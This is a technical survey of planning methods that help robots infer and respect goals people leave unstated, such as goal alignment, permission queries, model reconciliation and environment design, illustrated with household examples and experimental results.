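| Person needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | 0 | Never finishes | 0 |
| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Open cupboard reveals expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the new method, the robot used extra steps to put everything back where the person expected it, walk round the sign and close the cupboard. The robot that assumed perfect vision put all the dishes and utensils in the cupboard most convenient for a person who knew where to find them.

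These are demonstrations in one small kitchen, and the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. They call obtaining this information an important challenge and suggest inferring it from what people do. The reward also penalizes the person's false belief only if it makes them do worse later. If the robot broke a vase and replaced it with a cheap copy, and the person never found out or lost anything by it, the robot would receive no penalty for the false belief.

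In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith use planning models that include fluents for what each agent believes, as far as the planning agent can tell. A program can then generate preferences, for example that every agent be right about every fact, and turn them into costs much as the fluent-preserving compilation does.

They tried this on puzzles in which agents walk around and make true or false announcements. In one puzzle with eight agents, the shortest plan the planner found without preferences had 4 steps. With a preference for true beliefs, it found a 19-step plan that satisfied 63 of the 128 preferences. At most 64 could hold together, because the list included beliefs that contradict each other. In another eight-agent puzzle, the planner satisfied only 37 within its 30-second search limit.

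Automatic preferences save the person from having to think of every belief that might matter, but they are as indiscriminate as counting fluents. For example, a household robot designed to keep everyone's beliefs accurate would tell the guest of honour about a surprise party.

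## Inferring the intended goal from the person's mistaken beliefs

To be more selective about what it protects, a planner needs information about what people want. Mechergui and Sreedharan's goal alignment gets some of that information from the person's mistaken beliefs about the robot. People often leave something out of a goal because they expect the robot to take care of it through its actions. Given information about these expectations, a planner can infer the outcome they intended and look for its own way to reach it.

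The approach comes from human-aware AI, which includes research on explaining what robots do. One of its methods, model reconciliation, uses explanations to bring the person's beliefs closer to the robot's model. Goal alignment instead uses those beliefs as evidence of the goal the person intended, without trying to change them.

### Simulating the plan in the person's own model

Write T(π, I, D) for the state that results from carrying out the action sequence π from initial state I under model D. In this notation, a stated goal Gᴴ is misaligned with the true goal G* if there is a π such that

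T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊇ Gᴴ but T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ) ⊉ G*

The superscript R marks the robot's model and H the human's. The planner doesn't know G*, but it receives:

- Dᴿ and Iᴿ, the robot's planning model and initial state.
- Dᴴ and Iᴴ, the person's mental model, meaning what they believe about the robot's actions and the initial state.
- Gᴴ, the stated goal.
- πᴴ, a plan that the person thinks would give them what they want.
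- The person's yes-or-no answers to questions about whether a single fluent is part of their goal.

The central step is to simulate πᴴ in the person's model, which gives the state they expect:

S = T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ)

If the plan would satisfy the person in the world as they imagine it, then everything they want is true in S. What they asked for is also part of what they want, so

Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ S

Suppose the person in the desk errand thinks the direct route misses the vase. In their model, drive-direct deletes only at-start. They state the goal {at-desk} and offer drive-direct as their plan, so S = {at-desk, vase-intact}. In the robot's model, the direct route ends in {at-desk}, but the detour reaches everything in S. The robot takes the detour and the vase survives, although nobody mentioned it and the robot asked no questions. If the planner had simulated the person's plan in the robot's model,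 it would have predicted {at-desk} and treated the vase as unimportant.

The robot tries to match the outcome the person expects, but its plan may be completely different from theirs. So any wishes about how the robot reaches that outcome must be expressed as fluents of the final state, as zone-unentered did for the forbidden area. If a fluent must be false at the end, the model needs a second fluent that is true whenever the first is false.

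### Choosing the questions

Often the robot can't reach all of S and has to find out which parts matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan expect a question like "Is that all you want?" to fail, because people's omissions reflect what they believe about the task as well as what they forget. Someone who asks for tea wouldn't think to request water in it, but they can easily answer if the robot asks whether they would mind tea made without water.

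The algorithm works as follows:

1. If the robot can't achieve Gᴴ, report that no plan exists.
2. If the robot can reach a state that contains all of S, use that plan and ask nothing.
3. Otherwise, put the fluents of S that aren't in Gᴴ into a list Q, and ask about them one at a time.
4. After a yes, move the fluent from Q to a set C of confirmed fluents. If the robot can't achieve Gᴴ ∪ C, report that no plan exists.
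5. After a no, drop the fluent from Q. If the robot can now achieve Gᴴ ∪ C ∪ Q, use that plan.
6. If Q runs out, plan for Gᴴ ∪ C.

These stopping rules are correct because the true goal always lies between two sets that the planner can test:

Gᴴ ∪ C ⊆ G* ⊆ Gᴴ ∪ C ∪ Q

If the robot can't achieve the smaller set, it can't achieve G*. Any plan that achieves the larger set also achieves G*, even if the planner doesn't know exactly what G* is. Each answer either enlarges the smaller set or shrinks the larger one, so the procedure always ends.

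A good order saves questions. To estimate how likely the person is to want a fluent f, the planner finds π_f, the cheapest plan in the person's model that achieves both Gᴴ and f, and sets

p(f ∈ G*) ∝ exp(−β · |cost(πᴴ) − cost(π_f)|)

The formula assumes that people seldom go to extra trouble for nothing. If somebody's plan takes more effort than the stated goal requires, but no more than f requires, wanting f would explain the extra effort. A larger β models people as sticking more closely to the plan that takes the least effort. Mechergui and Sreedharan set β to 1.

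The value of asking about f is then

p · V₁ + (1 − p) · V₀

where V₁ and V₀ estimate how certain the planner would be, after a yes or a no, about whether the robot can achieve the true goal. V₁ is 1 if the robot can't achieve f, because a yes would then end the search. Otherwise it is the product of the probabilities of all the expected fluents that the robot can't achieve. V₀ is the same product with f left out. These are rough approximations, but they affect only the number of questions, not whether the final plan is right.

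### Tea from the top shelf

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, a person asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the person wants good ones. The person's plan is for the robot to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. They don't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

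Suppose, using invented numbers, that every step costs 1 and that the robot's arm can reach the good leaves from the floor, which the person also doesn't know. The person expects four fluents besides the tea to be true at the end.

| Expected fluent | Cost of cheapest plan in the person's model | Gap from 5 | Weight, e^(−gap) | Can the robot achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good-leaves-used | 5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
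| ladder-used | 5 | 0 | 1 | No |
| ladder-by-cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 | Yes |
| made-with-water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 | Yes |

In the person's model, tea from the poor leaves would cost only 2. Wanting good leaves would fully explain why they planned five steps, but so would wanting to see the robot use the ladder, and we can't tell from the costs which they wanted.

The formula gives only relative weights, which become probabilities when multiplied by 0.8. The question about ladder-used has a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, because either answer settles whether a plan exists, while every other question has a value of 0.8. The robot therefore asks first whether using the ladder matters. If the person says yes, no plan exists. If they say no, the robot can achieve everything else in S, so it stops asking and makes tea with the good leaves.

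The robot also carries the ladder to the cupboard and leaves it there, because the person expected the ladder to end up there, the robot can put it there, and none of the person's answers has ruled this out. The algorithm minimizes the number of questions it asks the person, but not the amount of work the robot does.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Every way of making tea in the person's model uses water, so water explains none of the extra effort and gets the lowest weight. But water was the example of something too obvious to mention, so the formula assigns low probability to the wishes people are most likely to leave unstated.

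In Mechergui and Sreedharan's own version, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, with a maximum of 8. If there were eight candidate fluents and only the ladder question mattered, a random order would take 4.5 questions on average, so the ordering may have contributed very little here.

### Why goal alignment is hard to compute

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in this class, which include determining whether a classical planning problem has a solution.

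The proof turns any classical planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot gets the original model, and the true goal is the original goal. The person's model contains one action that has no preconditions and achieves the whole goal, and their plan is just that action. The robot may ask about every fluent and so learn the full goal, but it still has to determine whether it can achieve that goal. A fast method for goal alignment would therefore also be a fast method for every classical planning problem.

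The difficulty in this proof comes from planning rather than from people. Planners often work well in practice despite the worst case, but the algorithm has to run a planner many times, once per candidate fluent to compute the weights and again after each answer.

### Results on 25 competition problems

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on competition problems with one predicate missing from each goal. They created the mental models by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects from the real models. A person with such a model would think that the robot can do more than it can, and that its actions undo less than they do. No people took part, so the answers came from the recorded full goals.

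| Domain (five problems each) | Candidate fluents per problem | Problems without questions | Average questions in the other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 3–8 | 0 | 5.2 |
| Driverlog | 21–26 | 4 | 14.1 |
| Elevators | 24–25 | 3 | 10.4 |
| Logistics | 12–13 | 2 | 10.3 |
| Rover | 42–69 | 4 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could reach the entire expected state and asked no questions. In the other 12, it asked about 63% of the candidate fluents overall, and about 90% in Blocksworld. Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute the small gain in Blocksworld to its small number of fluents. The random deletions may also have contributed, because a person who believes that lifting a block leaves it on the table can expect a final state in which the block is both on the table and on another block. The robot can't produce that state, so it has to ask.

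The experiments compared the method only with asking about every candidate. The savings may come mostly from the stopping rules, and testing the same rules with a random order would have shown how much the probability formula adds. Computation was fast, averaging at most about 35 seconds per problem, but few people are likely to answer 29 questions about one errand.

### When the person and the robot use different fluents

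Goal alignment lets the two models disagree about actions and the initial state, but both must use the same set of fluents. Learned models are likely to violate this assumption.

Suppose the robot has the two-fluent model, without vase-intact, while the person's model uses all three fluents. The person's plan again gives S = {at-desk, vase-intact}. If the planner treats vase-intact as unachievable, the robot asks about it, the person says yes, and the robot reports that no plan exists, although the detour would have worked. If the planner ignores fluents that its model lacks, only {at-desk} remains and the robot drives through the vase.

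Conversely, a model learned from photographs may have 35 unnamed bits, none of which appears in the person's mental model. Simulating the person's plan then gives no values for the bits, and the person can't say whether bit 12 should be true.

A mismatch is harder to detect when the person and the learned model use the same name with different meanings. If the learned predicate vase-intact stays true for a cracked vase, the person can confirm that they want vase-intact and still get a plan that cracks the vase, with nothing in the algorithm's output to reveal the problem.

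Mechergui and Sreedharan say that other methods can "easily relax this assumption", citing 2022 work by Sreedharan and others on giving symbolic explanations when a system's internal representation is inscrutable. They don't build or test the combination, and "easily" seems optimistic. Combining the methods would first require solving ontology identification for the person's concepts, and it wouldn't help the two-fluent robot. An occasional mistake about a concept might also be tolerable in an explanation but lead to a broken vase if it occurs in a plan.

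### A known mental model and a correct plan

The planner also needs the person's complete mental model, and an error in it can be dangerous. Suppose the designers assume the person knows that the direct route breaks the vase, but the person doesn't know this. The planner simulates drive-direct in this wrong mental model and gets {at-desk}. It therefore treats the breakage as something the person accepted, and the robot takes the direct route. If the designers had instead underestimated the person's knowledge, S would usually have contained extra fluents, and the robot would have asked unnecessary questions or done unnecessary work.

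A person who has never examined a learned model may have no definite beliefs about most of its actions. A formal model of that person's beliefs must still give every action preconditions and effects, so whoever writes it has to invent the missing beliefs.

Even with the right mental model, Mechergui and Sreedharan's method requires a plan that achieves the true goal in that model. It therefore depends on the person reasoning correctly, although they list faulty reasoning among the causes of badly stated goals. Suppose the person wants the ladder back in the shed afterwards but forgets to include that step. The fluent ladder-in-shed is then false in S, so the robot never asks about it. Incomplete plans are a realistic worry because participants in Porfirio and colleagues' tablet study left out so much. The method also requires the person to write out a plan, which is much of the work a planner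 is supposed to save.

### From goals to reward functions

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat a reward function as a means of getting the behaviour a person expects. The person chooses a reward that would produce that behaviour if the world were as they imagine it.

An expectation is a limit on how often the robot visits a set of states, with later visits counting for less. Let x(s) be this discounted frequency for state s under a policy π. The expectation x(s) = 0 means that the robot must avoid s, and x(s) > 0 means that it must visit s. A reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's model violates at least one expectation.

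Mechergui and Sreedharan illustrate this with two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state where the robot can do nothing further, but the person has mixed up the switches. Any reward that produces the right behaviour in the person's model favours the wrong switch in reality, and the person would reject any reward that favours the right switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single "true" reward for a robot to recover, although the expectation of reaching the safe state makes sense in both models.

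The example works only because the reward depends on pressing a switch. If the person could reward arrival at the safe state, the same reward would work for both models. This is a reason to state objectives in terms of outcomes where possible, but it weakens the example as an argument against looking for a true reward.

To recover the expectations, the planner works out which policies would be optimal for the stated reward in the person's model. The forbidden states must be among those that no optimal policy visits, and the required states among those that every optimal policy visits, because otherwise the person would have rejected the reward. The planner can't identify these states just by looking for high and low rewards, because people also reward intermediate steps as hints and ignore states they consider inevitable or impossible.

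The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that visits every possibly required state and avoids every possibly forbidden one. A linear program finds the states that stand in the way by minimizing the total of the violations d(s), where

x(s) = d(s) for possibly forbidden states, and x(s) + d(s) ≥ ε for possibly required states

The robot asks about states where d(s) is positive and tries again. Here ε is a small positive number. The published constraint has 0 instead of ε, so every policy satisfies it and it would never force a visit.

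In five kinds of grid world with up to 144 cells, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the world and its size. Every case took less than five minutes. An older query method solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested a simplified form of inverse reward design, which infers a reward from the one the person wrote. Its policies violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That result is weak evidence about inverse reward design itself, because the researchers had removed its inference step and it couldn't ask questions. The expectation-based method is guaranteed to avoid violations if it has the correct mental model and the person answers correctly.

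### Several possible mental models

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, start with a set of possible mental models instead of a single known one, and they don't need a plan from the person. They focus on things people never mention because they think there is no alternative, like the water in the tea.

In their example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city centre. In the tourist's model, the river crossing is a bottleneck, a state that every route to the goal passes through. The tourist may have been looking forward to the crossing but saw no need to mention it. A planner that knows about the metro may send them underground instead.

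The planner collects the bottlenecks from all the possible mental models. If the robot can visit all of them on the way to the goal, the planner asks no questions. Otherwise it asks which ones matter, starting with those the robot can't visit at all. Tulli and colleagues argue that no other starting point needs fewer questions on average, because the planner would have to resolve those cases eventually.

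They add that the set can always include every possible mental model. But for any state, there is some model in which the only route to the goal passes through that state. Every state that the person could have in mind then becomes a candidate, and the mental models no longer narrow down the candidates, so somebody still has to know roughly what the person believes.

On 8×8 grids in three of four simulated worlds, the planner needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when asking about every candidate. In the fourth world, which consists of rooms joined by doors, both approaches needed about 3.2. Each configuration had only three runs, and Tulli and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work.

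### Language models in place of the algorithm

A language model might infer the intended goal without these methods. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gave four open language models the robot's and the person's planning models, the person's plan and an incomplete goal, and told them to name the full goal. The 500 problems came from five competition domains. In each problem, the person wrongly believed that two to four extra facts were true at the start, and so expected a shorter plan than was actually possible.

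None of the language models asked a question unprompted. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan told three of them to ask questions, and another language model, with access to the full goal, answered in place of a person. The table shows how often the two models with results in all five domains named the whole goal and nothing else when the final request was worded the same way.

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after asking |
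|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocksworld but made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. After asking, both models added unwanted predicates to their answers more often, from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. Lack of information can't fully explain the low scores, because the simulated person often listed every part of the goal. The simulated person also made false statements, and a real person would answer differently. The percentages exclude unfinished runs, which made up about a third of the runs in Rovers. Sikes and Sreedharan tested no paid models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

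Their scoring is also stricter than a planner needs. An answer with one extra predicate counts as wrong, but a plan that achieves something extra can still satisfy the person, as it did in the 13 competition problems without questions. A missing predicate is more serious because the resulting plan may leave out something the person wants. Asking raised the share of hidden predicates Gemma found in every domain, from between 30% and 49% to between 37% and 66%, though it still missed at least a third of them.

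## Asking the person, explaining the model or changing it

Goal alignment uses the person's mental model to decide what to ask. A planner can still ask useful questions without knowing anything about the person's beliefs. Researchers have also tried keeping the stated goal and either correcting the person's beliefs or the planning model, or changing the room.

### Asking what the robot may change

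In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot asks a person which features of its surroundings it may change. A feature is a variable, such as whether a door is open, and corresponds to a fluent. The robot knows that it may change some features and must not change others, and it treats the rest as forbidden until the person says otherwise. If the person doesn't mention the vase, the robot must not break it, whereas a classical planner may break anything the goal doesn't mention.

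In the three-fluent desk errand, the robot knows it may change its own position but has no information about the vase. The detour changes only the position, so the robot takes it without asking. In the five-fluent version, the detour also opens a door and turns on a light, so both routes change something the person hasn't allowed. The planner that counted changed fluents broke the vase here. Zhang and colleagues' robot would ask, and could take the detour once the person allowed the open door and the light.

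Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), deal with cases like this, where the robot has no permitted plan yet. They aim to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In the five-fluent room, permission to break the vase would be enough for a plan. To prove that no permitted plan exists, the robot would need two refusals, one about the vase and one about either the door or the light.

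#### Choosing one question

In other cases, a permitted plan exists but is slow. The 2018 method lets the robot interrupt the person once to ask about at most k features, which may allow a faster plan.

The robot first works out which features could matter. It plans as if it could change everything it is unsure about, and notes what that plan changes. It then plans again with those changes forbidden, and repeats this until it has covered every combination of the features it has found. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot must turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Three slower routes go through a closed door, and two of those also require moving a box. No route worth taking involves the third box or the outside door, so the robot never asks about them.

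Next, it compares the possible questions by their regret, meaning how much worse off it could be than if it had asked something else. Let V(Q, C) be the value of the best permitted plan after a question about the features in Q, if C is the set of features the person would let the robot change. The maximum regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [V(Q′, C) − V(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other question about the same number of features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

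Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing the carpet takes 6 steps. Going through the door takes 9 steps if the robot moves box 1, 10 if it moves box 2, and 12 if it goes around both boxes. A route that changes nothing takes 20 steps. The robot may ask about two features.

| Question | Worst case for this question | Steps after this question | Steps after the best alternative | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
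| Carpet and door | The person would allow only the door and box 1 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | The person would allow only the door and box 1 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Door and box 1 | The person would allow only the carpet | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. The calculation doesn't use any estimate of how likely the person is to agree, so the planner needs no information about the person. But this means it would treat a vase the same way as a carpet. If the 6-step route broke a vase instead of dirtying a carpet, the robot would use half of its only question to ask about something almost anyone would refuse.

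Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and its running time grew much more slowly with k than the search's did. Its advantage over quicker, less careful methods was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. A program generated the answers, so the trials don't show whether people would understand such questions or answer them reliably.

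A yes-or-no question helps a person who hasn't foreseen the collision by making them think of the vase. It doesn't help if the feature is an unnamed bit. The method also assumes that the robot's model is complete.

### Offering several plans

A planner can also let the person choose between plans. Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a planner with little information about someone's preferences should return a set of plans that differ from one another. One way to measure the difference between two plans is to compare the sets of actions they use, A₁ and A₂:

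d = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

The direct route and the detour have no actions in common, so d = 1, the largest possible value. This is true even in the two-fluent model, which has no symbol for the vase. A person who knows where the vase stands can look at both plans and pick the detour, although they couldn't have written a goal that required it.

Both plans end in {at-desk} in the two-fluent model, so a planner that measured the difference between plans by comparing only their final states would treat them as duplicates and might show just one.

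The person also has to predict what each plan will do to the room, because the model doesn't provide that information. This is easy when the plans are two routes across a familiar office, but hopeless when each is a list of numbered actions that a program learned from photographs. Long plans add another problem, because a task with ten independent two-way choices has 1,024 possible plans, and a menu of five may not include the one that leaves the vase intact.

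### Telling the person what the model contains

In the version of model reconciliation that Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in 2017, the robot already has a plan that is optimal in its own model but may look odd to the person. A program searches for the smallest set of facts E that would make the plan optimal in the person's model too:

cost(π, Mᴴ + E) = cost of the cheapest plan in Mᴴ + E

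Here Mᴴ is the person's model, and Mᴴ + E is that model after they learn the facts in E. Suppose a cable blocks the direct route, so the robot takes the detour, and the person wonders why. If E contains the single fact that the cable is there, the detour is optimal in Mᴴ + E.

This kind of explanation doesn't help a person who thinks the direct route misses the vase. The robot plans to take the direct route, which is also the shortest plan in the person's model. The smallest explanation is empty, so the person finds out about the vase when it breaks. In a master's thesis, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, Sikes (2025) makes the similar objection that someone can understand why a robot acts as it does and still get side effects they didn't want.

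A stricter condition would fix this case. The program could keep adding facts until the person's model predicts the same final state as the robot's:

T(π, Iᴴ, Dᴴ + E) = T(π, Iᴿ, Dᴿ)

For the direct route, the smallest E now contains only the fact that driving direct makes vase-intact false. The person can then add vase-intact to the goal.

The person reads only the selected facts, so their effort needn't grow much with the vocabulary. The program has more to do, because if the two models differ in 20 facts, there are over a million possible explanations, and checking each one may require planning. The program also has to know the person's model, and the person has to understand the terms. Sikes describes work that relaxes both requirements. One approach varies the detail of the explanation with the person's expertise, and another looks for a single explanation that works for every model the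 person might have.

### Describing a planner in the person's own terms

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2022), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, start from the words the person already uses. Their program needs a simulator, an agent that can plan by any internal method, and the person's predicates, each with a small test for whether it is true in a simulator state. One test domain is a game in which a character called Link must defeat a monster, collect a key and leave by a door. The agent acts through keystrokes, so a list of its actions would explain very little.

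The program works as follows:

1. It gives the agent random tasks and records the states the agent passes through.
2. It translates each state into the person's predicates and removes consecutive repeats.
3. It treats each remaining change, from s to s′, as a possible capability. The add list is s′ \ s and the delete list is s \ s′. It then merges capabilities that differ only in which objects they involve.
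4. Where it is unsure of a precondition or effect, it finds a case in which two possible descriptions make different predictions. It asks the agent whether it can get from one state to another, and discards the description that the answer contradicts.

One resulting capability amounts to defeating the monster. If the monster is alive and next to Link, the agent can reach a state in which the monster is dead and its square is empty.

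#### A test with people

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 84. One group of 43 read descriptions of six learned capabilities, and the other 41 read descriptions of the keystrokes. For each of five pairs of pictures from the game, everyone then chose, from five options, the sequence that would lead from the first picture to the second. The people who had read about capabilities got more answers right and answered faster, and the difference in time was statistically significant for all five questions.

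Part of this advantage may come from the task, because a sequence of capabilities is shorter than the matching sequence of keystrokes. The study supports the claim that people can reason better about a planner when its description uses familiar terms, which would help someone who can't find or interpret the right fluent. But the participants didn't state any goals, so the study doesn't show that people would remember to protect the vase.

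#### What the description can miss

The person supplies the words, but somebody still has to write the tests for when each word applies. In Verma and colleagues' example of blocks in a simulator, block a counts as on block b if it has the same horizontal position and is higher up. By that test, a is on b even if another block lies between them.

The method's guarantees also assume what the paper calls local connectivity, which means that if the person's vocabulary gives two simulator states the same description, the agent must be able to get from either one to the other. This is reasonable when the vocabulary leaves out the direction Link is facing, because Link can turn round. The assumption fails when the vocabulary leaves out a vase that the agent can break but not repair. The guarantees therefore don't apply when the agent can do irreversible damage that the person has no word for.

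Even if the description has a word for the vase, it covers only what the agent can do. It could include one way of reaching the desk that breaks the vase and another that doesn't, and the person still couldn't tell from it which one the planner will choose for the goal {at-desk}.

### Learning a missing condition from demonstrations

A person who knows about the vase may find it easier to show the robot what to do. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang) uses demonstrations to repair a model that lacks some predicates. In the main example, a robot packs items into boxes using a model with no predicate for fragile items. For two items, one of them fragile, the robot's shortest plan puts both in one box and takes five actions. A teacher takes six, opening a second box to avoid stacking anything on the fragile item.

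The method assumes that the teacher always chooses an optimal plan from those that really work. If the robot's plan is better than the demonstration according to the robot's model, that model must be missing something. A program then invents a predicate and tries adding it to the preconditions and effects of actions and to the initial state. It accepts a revised model only if the demonstration reaches the goal in it, every demonstrated action is needed, and no better plan exists. Of the accepted models, it keeps all those with the fewest changes.

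#### The desk errand with an invented predicate

Suppose the robot has the two-fluent model and a teacher demonstrates the detour, using two actions where the model needs only one. The smallest repair adds an unknown condition p to the preconditions of drive-direct and makes p false in that room. The robot learns only that something prevented the direct route, not that p has anything to do with a vase.

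On the next errand, the robot can't observe whether p is true, so the planner treats both possibilities as equally likely. It then chooses the plan most likely to work across all the models it has kept. The direct route has a 1/2 probability of working and the detour has a probability of 1, so the robot takes the detour, even if somebody has removed the vase. If the detour is blocked, the planner sends the robot by the direct route, even though it estimates a 1/2 probability that the plan will fail.

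The repair also turns a preference into a statement about what is possible. This is harmless while the robot only needs to avoid the direct route, but it would be a mistake in an emergency, when the person would rather lose the vase than wait. And if a teacher took the detour just to enjoy the view, the program would add a false condition for that too.

#### Results

Sharma and colleagues removed predicates from two competition domains and used a planner to produce the demonstrations. With one predicate missing, plans from their main search method solved all 61 test problems, while plans from the unrepaired models solved none. On average, the successful plans were at most about one action longer than the best possible ones.

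The search became much slower when more predicates were missing. In the rover domain, where robots collect samples and take pictures, it took 11 to 80 seconds with one predicate missing and from 11 minutes to more than two hours with two. With three missing, a version that handles one demonstration at a time examined 1,175,000 models in about seven hours. A version that searched random parts of the space took 53 minutes, but in other tests it sometimes missed a necessary model.

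The predicates they removed in these tests were all false at the start, such as whether a rover had calibrated its camera. A vase, by contrast, starts out whole, and the robot has to keep it that way. The packing robot is closer to the vase case because the fragility it has to respect is there from the start, but Sharma and colleagues present it as a simulated demonstration without success rates.

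Real teachers will also make mistakes. Lindsay and Petrick's system, which builds a model together with an expert, allows for this by treating a plan the expert types in as tentative evidence, because typing errors are common. When the expert confirms steps of the system's own plan, it treats those steps as certain. Lindsay and Petrick had tried the system only on a simple domain in which a robot carries things with grippers.

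### Adding a word for the vase

A condition like p changes the robot's behaviour, but the person can't use it in a goal because nobody knows what it means. Soni and colleagues' system starts from the preference a person wants to state. If the preference involves a concept missing from the shared vocabulary, the system learns the concept from examples and adds it. The system also uses causal links between the new concept and concepts it already has, so the person has less labelling to do.

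For the desk errand, the person would label pictures of whole and broken vases, and a program would use them to train a test for vase-intact. A symbolic planner would also need to predict which actions break vases, which the test can't do. If the robot has kept its old recordings, a program can apply the test to them and relearn what each action does, with vase-intact as an added fluent. If it has kept only codes that are the same for whole and broken vases, no test can recover the difference, and somebody has to collect new data.

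This addresses the missing fluent directly, but only for a person who has already noticed that the concept is missing.

### Changing the room

The last option is to change the surroundings and leave the goal, the person and the robot as they are. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) proposes doing this so that the robot's result matches what the person expects. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot to water the plants in a greenhouse and expects it to use a watering pail, not knowing that it can use a hose. The robot sprays the plants and the heat lamps above them, the lamps shatter, and the sparks start a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented this.

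Goal state divergence is the set of fluents that are true in only one of two final states, the one the person expects and the one the robot reaches:

T(πᴴ, Iᴴ, Dᴴ) Δ T(πᴿ, Iᴿ, Dᴿ)

The designer usually doesn't know which plan the person has in mind, so Sikes and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest divergence over all pairs of plans that reach the goal. For the person who thinks the direct route misses the vase, the smallest divergence is 0, because the robot's detour ends as expected, and the largest is 1, because its direct route ends with one fluent different. If somebody blocks the direct route with a chair, both are 0, and the robot can't surprise the person.

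#### Finding a change

An ordinary planner can compute both the largest and the smallest divergence. The compiled problem contains two copies of every fluent, one for each model. The planner first finds a plan in the person's model, then one in the robot's, and then compares the two final states one fluent at a time. To find the largest divergence, the compiled problem gives each match a penalty so large that an optimal solution has as few matches as possible. To find the smallest, it penalizes each mismatch by that amount instead.

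The design algorithm tries sets of one change, then two, and so on. It uses the planner to find changes that bring the smallest divergence to 0, then checks whether the largest divergence is low enough.

The method can require drastic changes because the largest divergence covers every possible plan, even implausible ones. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse makes the robot less likely to use it, but only removing the hose changes the bound, because the robot could still fetch it under some plan.

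The measure also rewards a match between expectation and result, whether or not the result is good. In the desk errand, the algorithm could bring the largest divergence to 0 by making vase-intact false at the start in both models, which in the real room means breaking the vase before the robot sets off. The designer, who supplies the list of allowed changes, has to leave such options out.

#### Results

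Sikes and colleagues tested the algorithm on 25 problems from five competition domains. They created the person's model by deleting five random facts from the initial state. The algorithm took 4 to 118 seconds and was 1.5 to about 5 times as fast as trying the possible changes one by one. In one problem about moving crates, it took 35.6 seconds instead of 188.6.

These tests measure speed, not protection against side effects. To ensure that a solution existed, the researchers rewrote the goals so that every plan led to the same final state, which meant the goals were no longer incomplete.

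### Effort and prior knowledge

Of these methods, environment design requires the least from the person on each errand, because they only state a goal. A designer does the work instead, and has to know what the person believes and which changes to the environment are acceptable. Like goal alignment, the method assumes that both models use the same fluents.

| Method | Situation it can help with | What the person does | What they must already know |
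|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about permission | Unforeseen effect, expected common sense | Answers yes or no | What each feature means |
| A choice of plans | Missing fluent | Compares plans | What each plan will do to the room |
| Model reconciliation with the stricter condition | Unforeseen effect | Reads a few facts and revises the goal | What the terms mean |
| Description in the person's terms | Unclear symbol, unknown fluent | Supplies a vocabulary and reads the description | Which concepts matter |
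| Domain concretization | Missing fluent | Demonstrates tasks | The best way to do them, allowing for what the robot's model omits |
| Vocabulary expansion | Missing fluent | Labels examples | That the concept is missing |
| Environment design | Unforeseen effect, expected common sense | States the goal | Nothing further |

A larger vocabulary affects these tasks differently. Zhang and colleagues' robot ignores features that no useful plan would change, so adding irrelevant fluents wouldn't add questions. But a learned model may describe one event with many fluents. If opening a door changes five of them, the robot needs permission to change all five, and a single question about four features can't make that route available. Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping features that are sure to get the same answer, such as all the boxes in a room, but somebody has to know that the answers will match.

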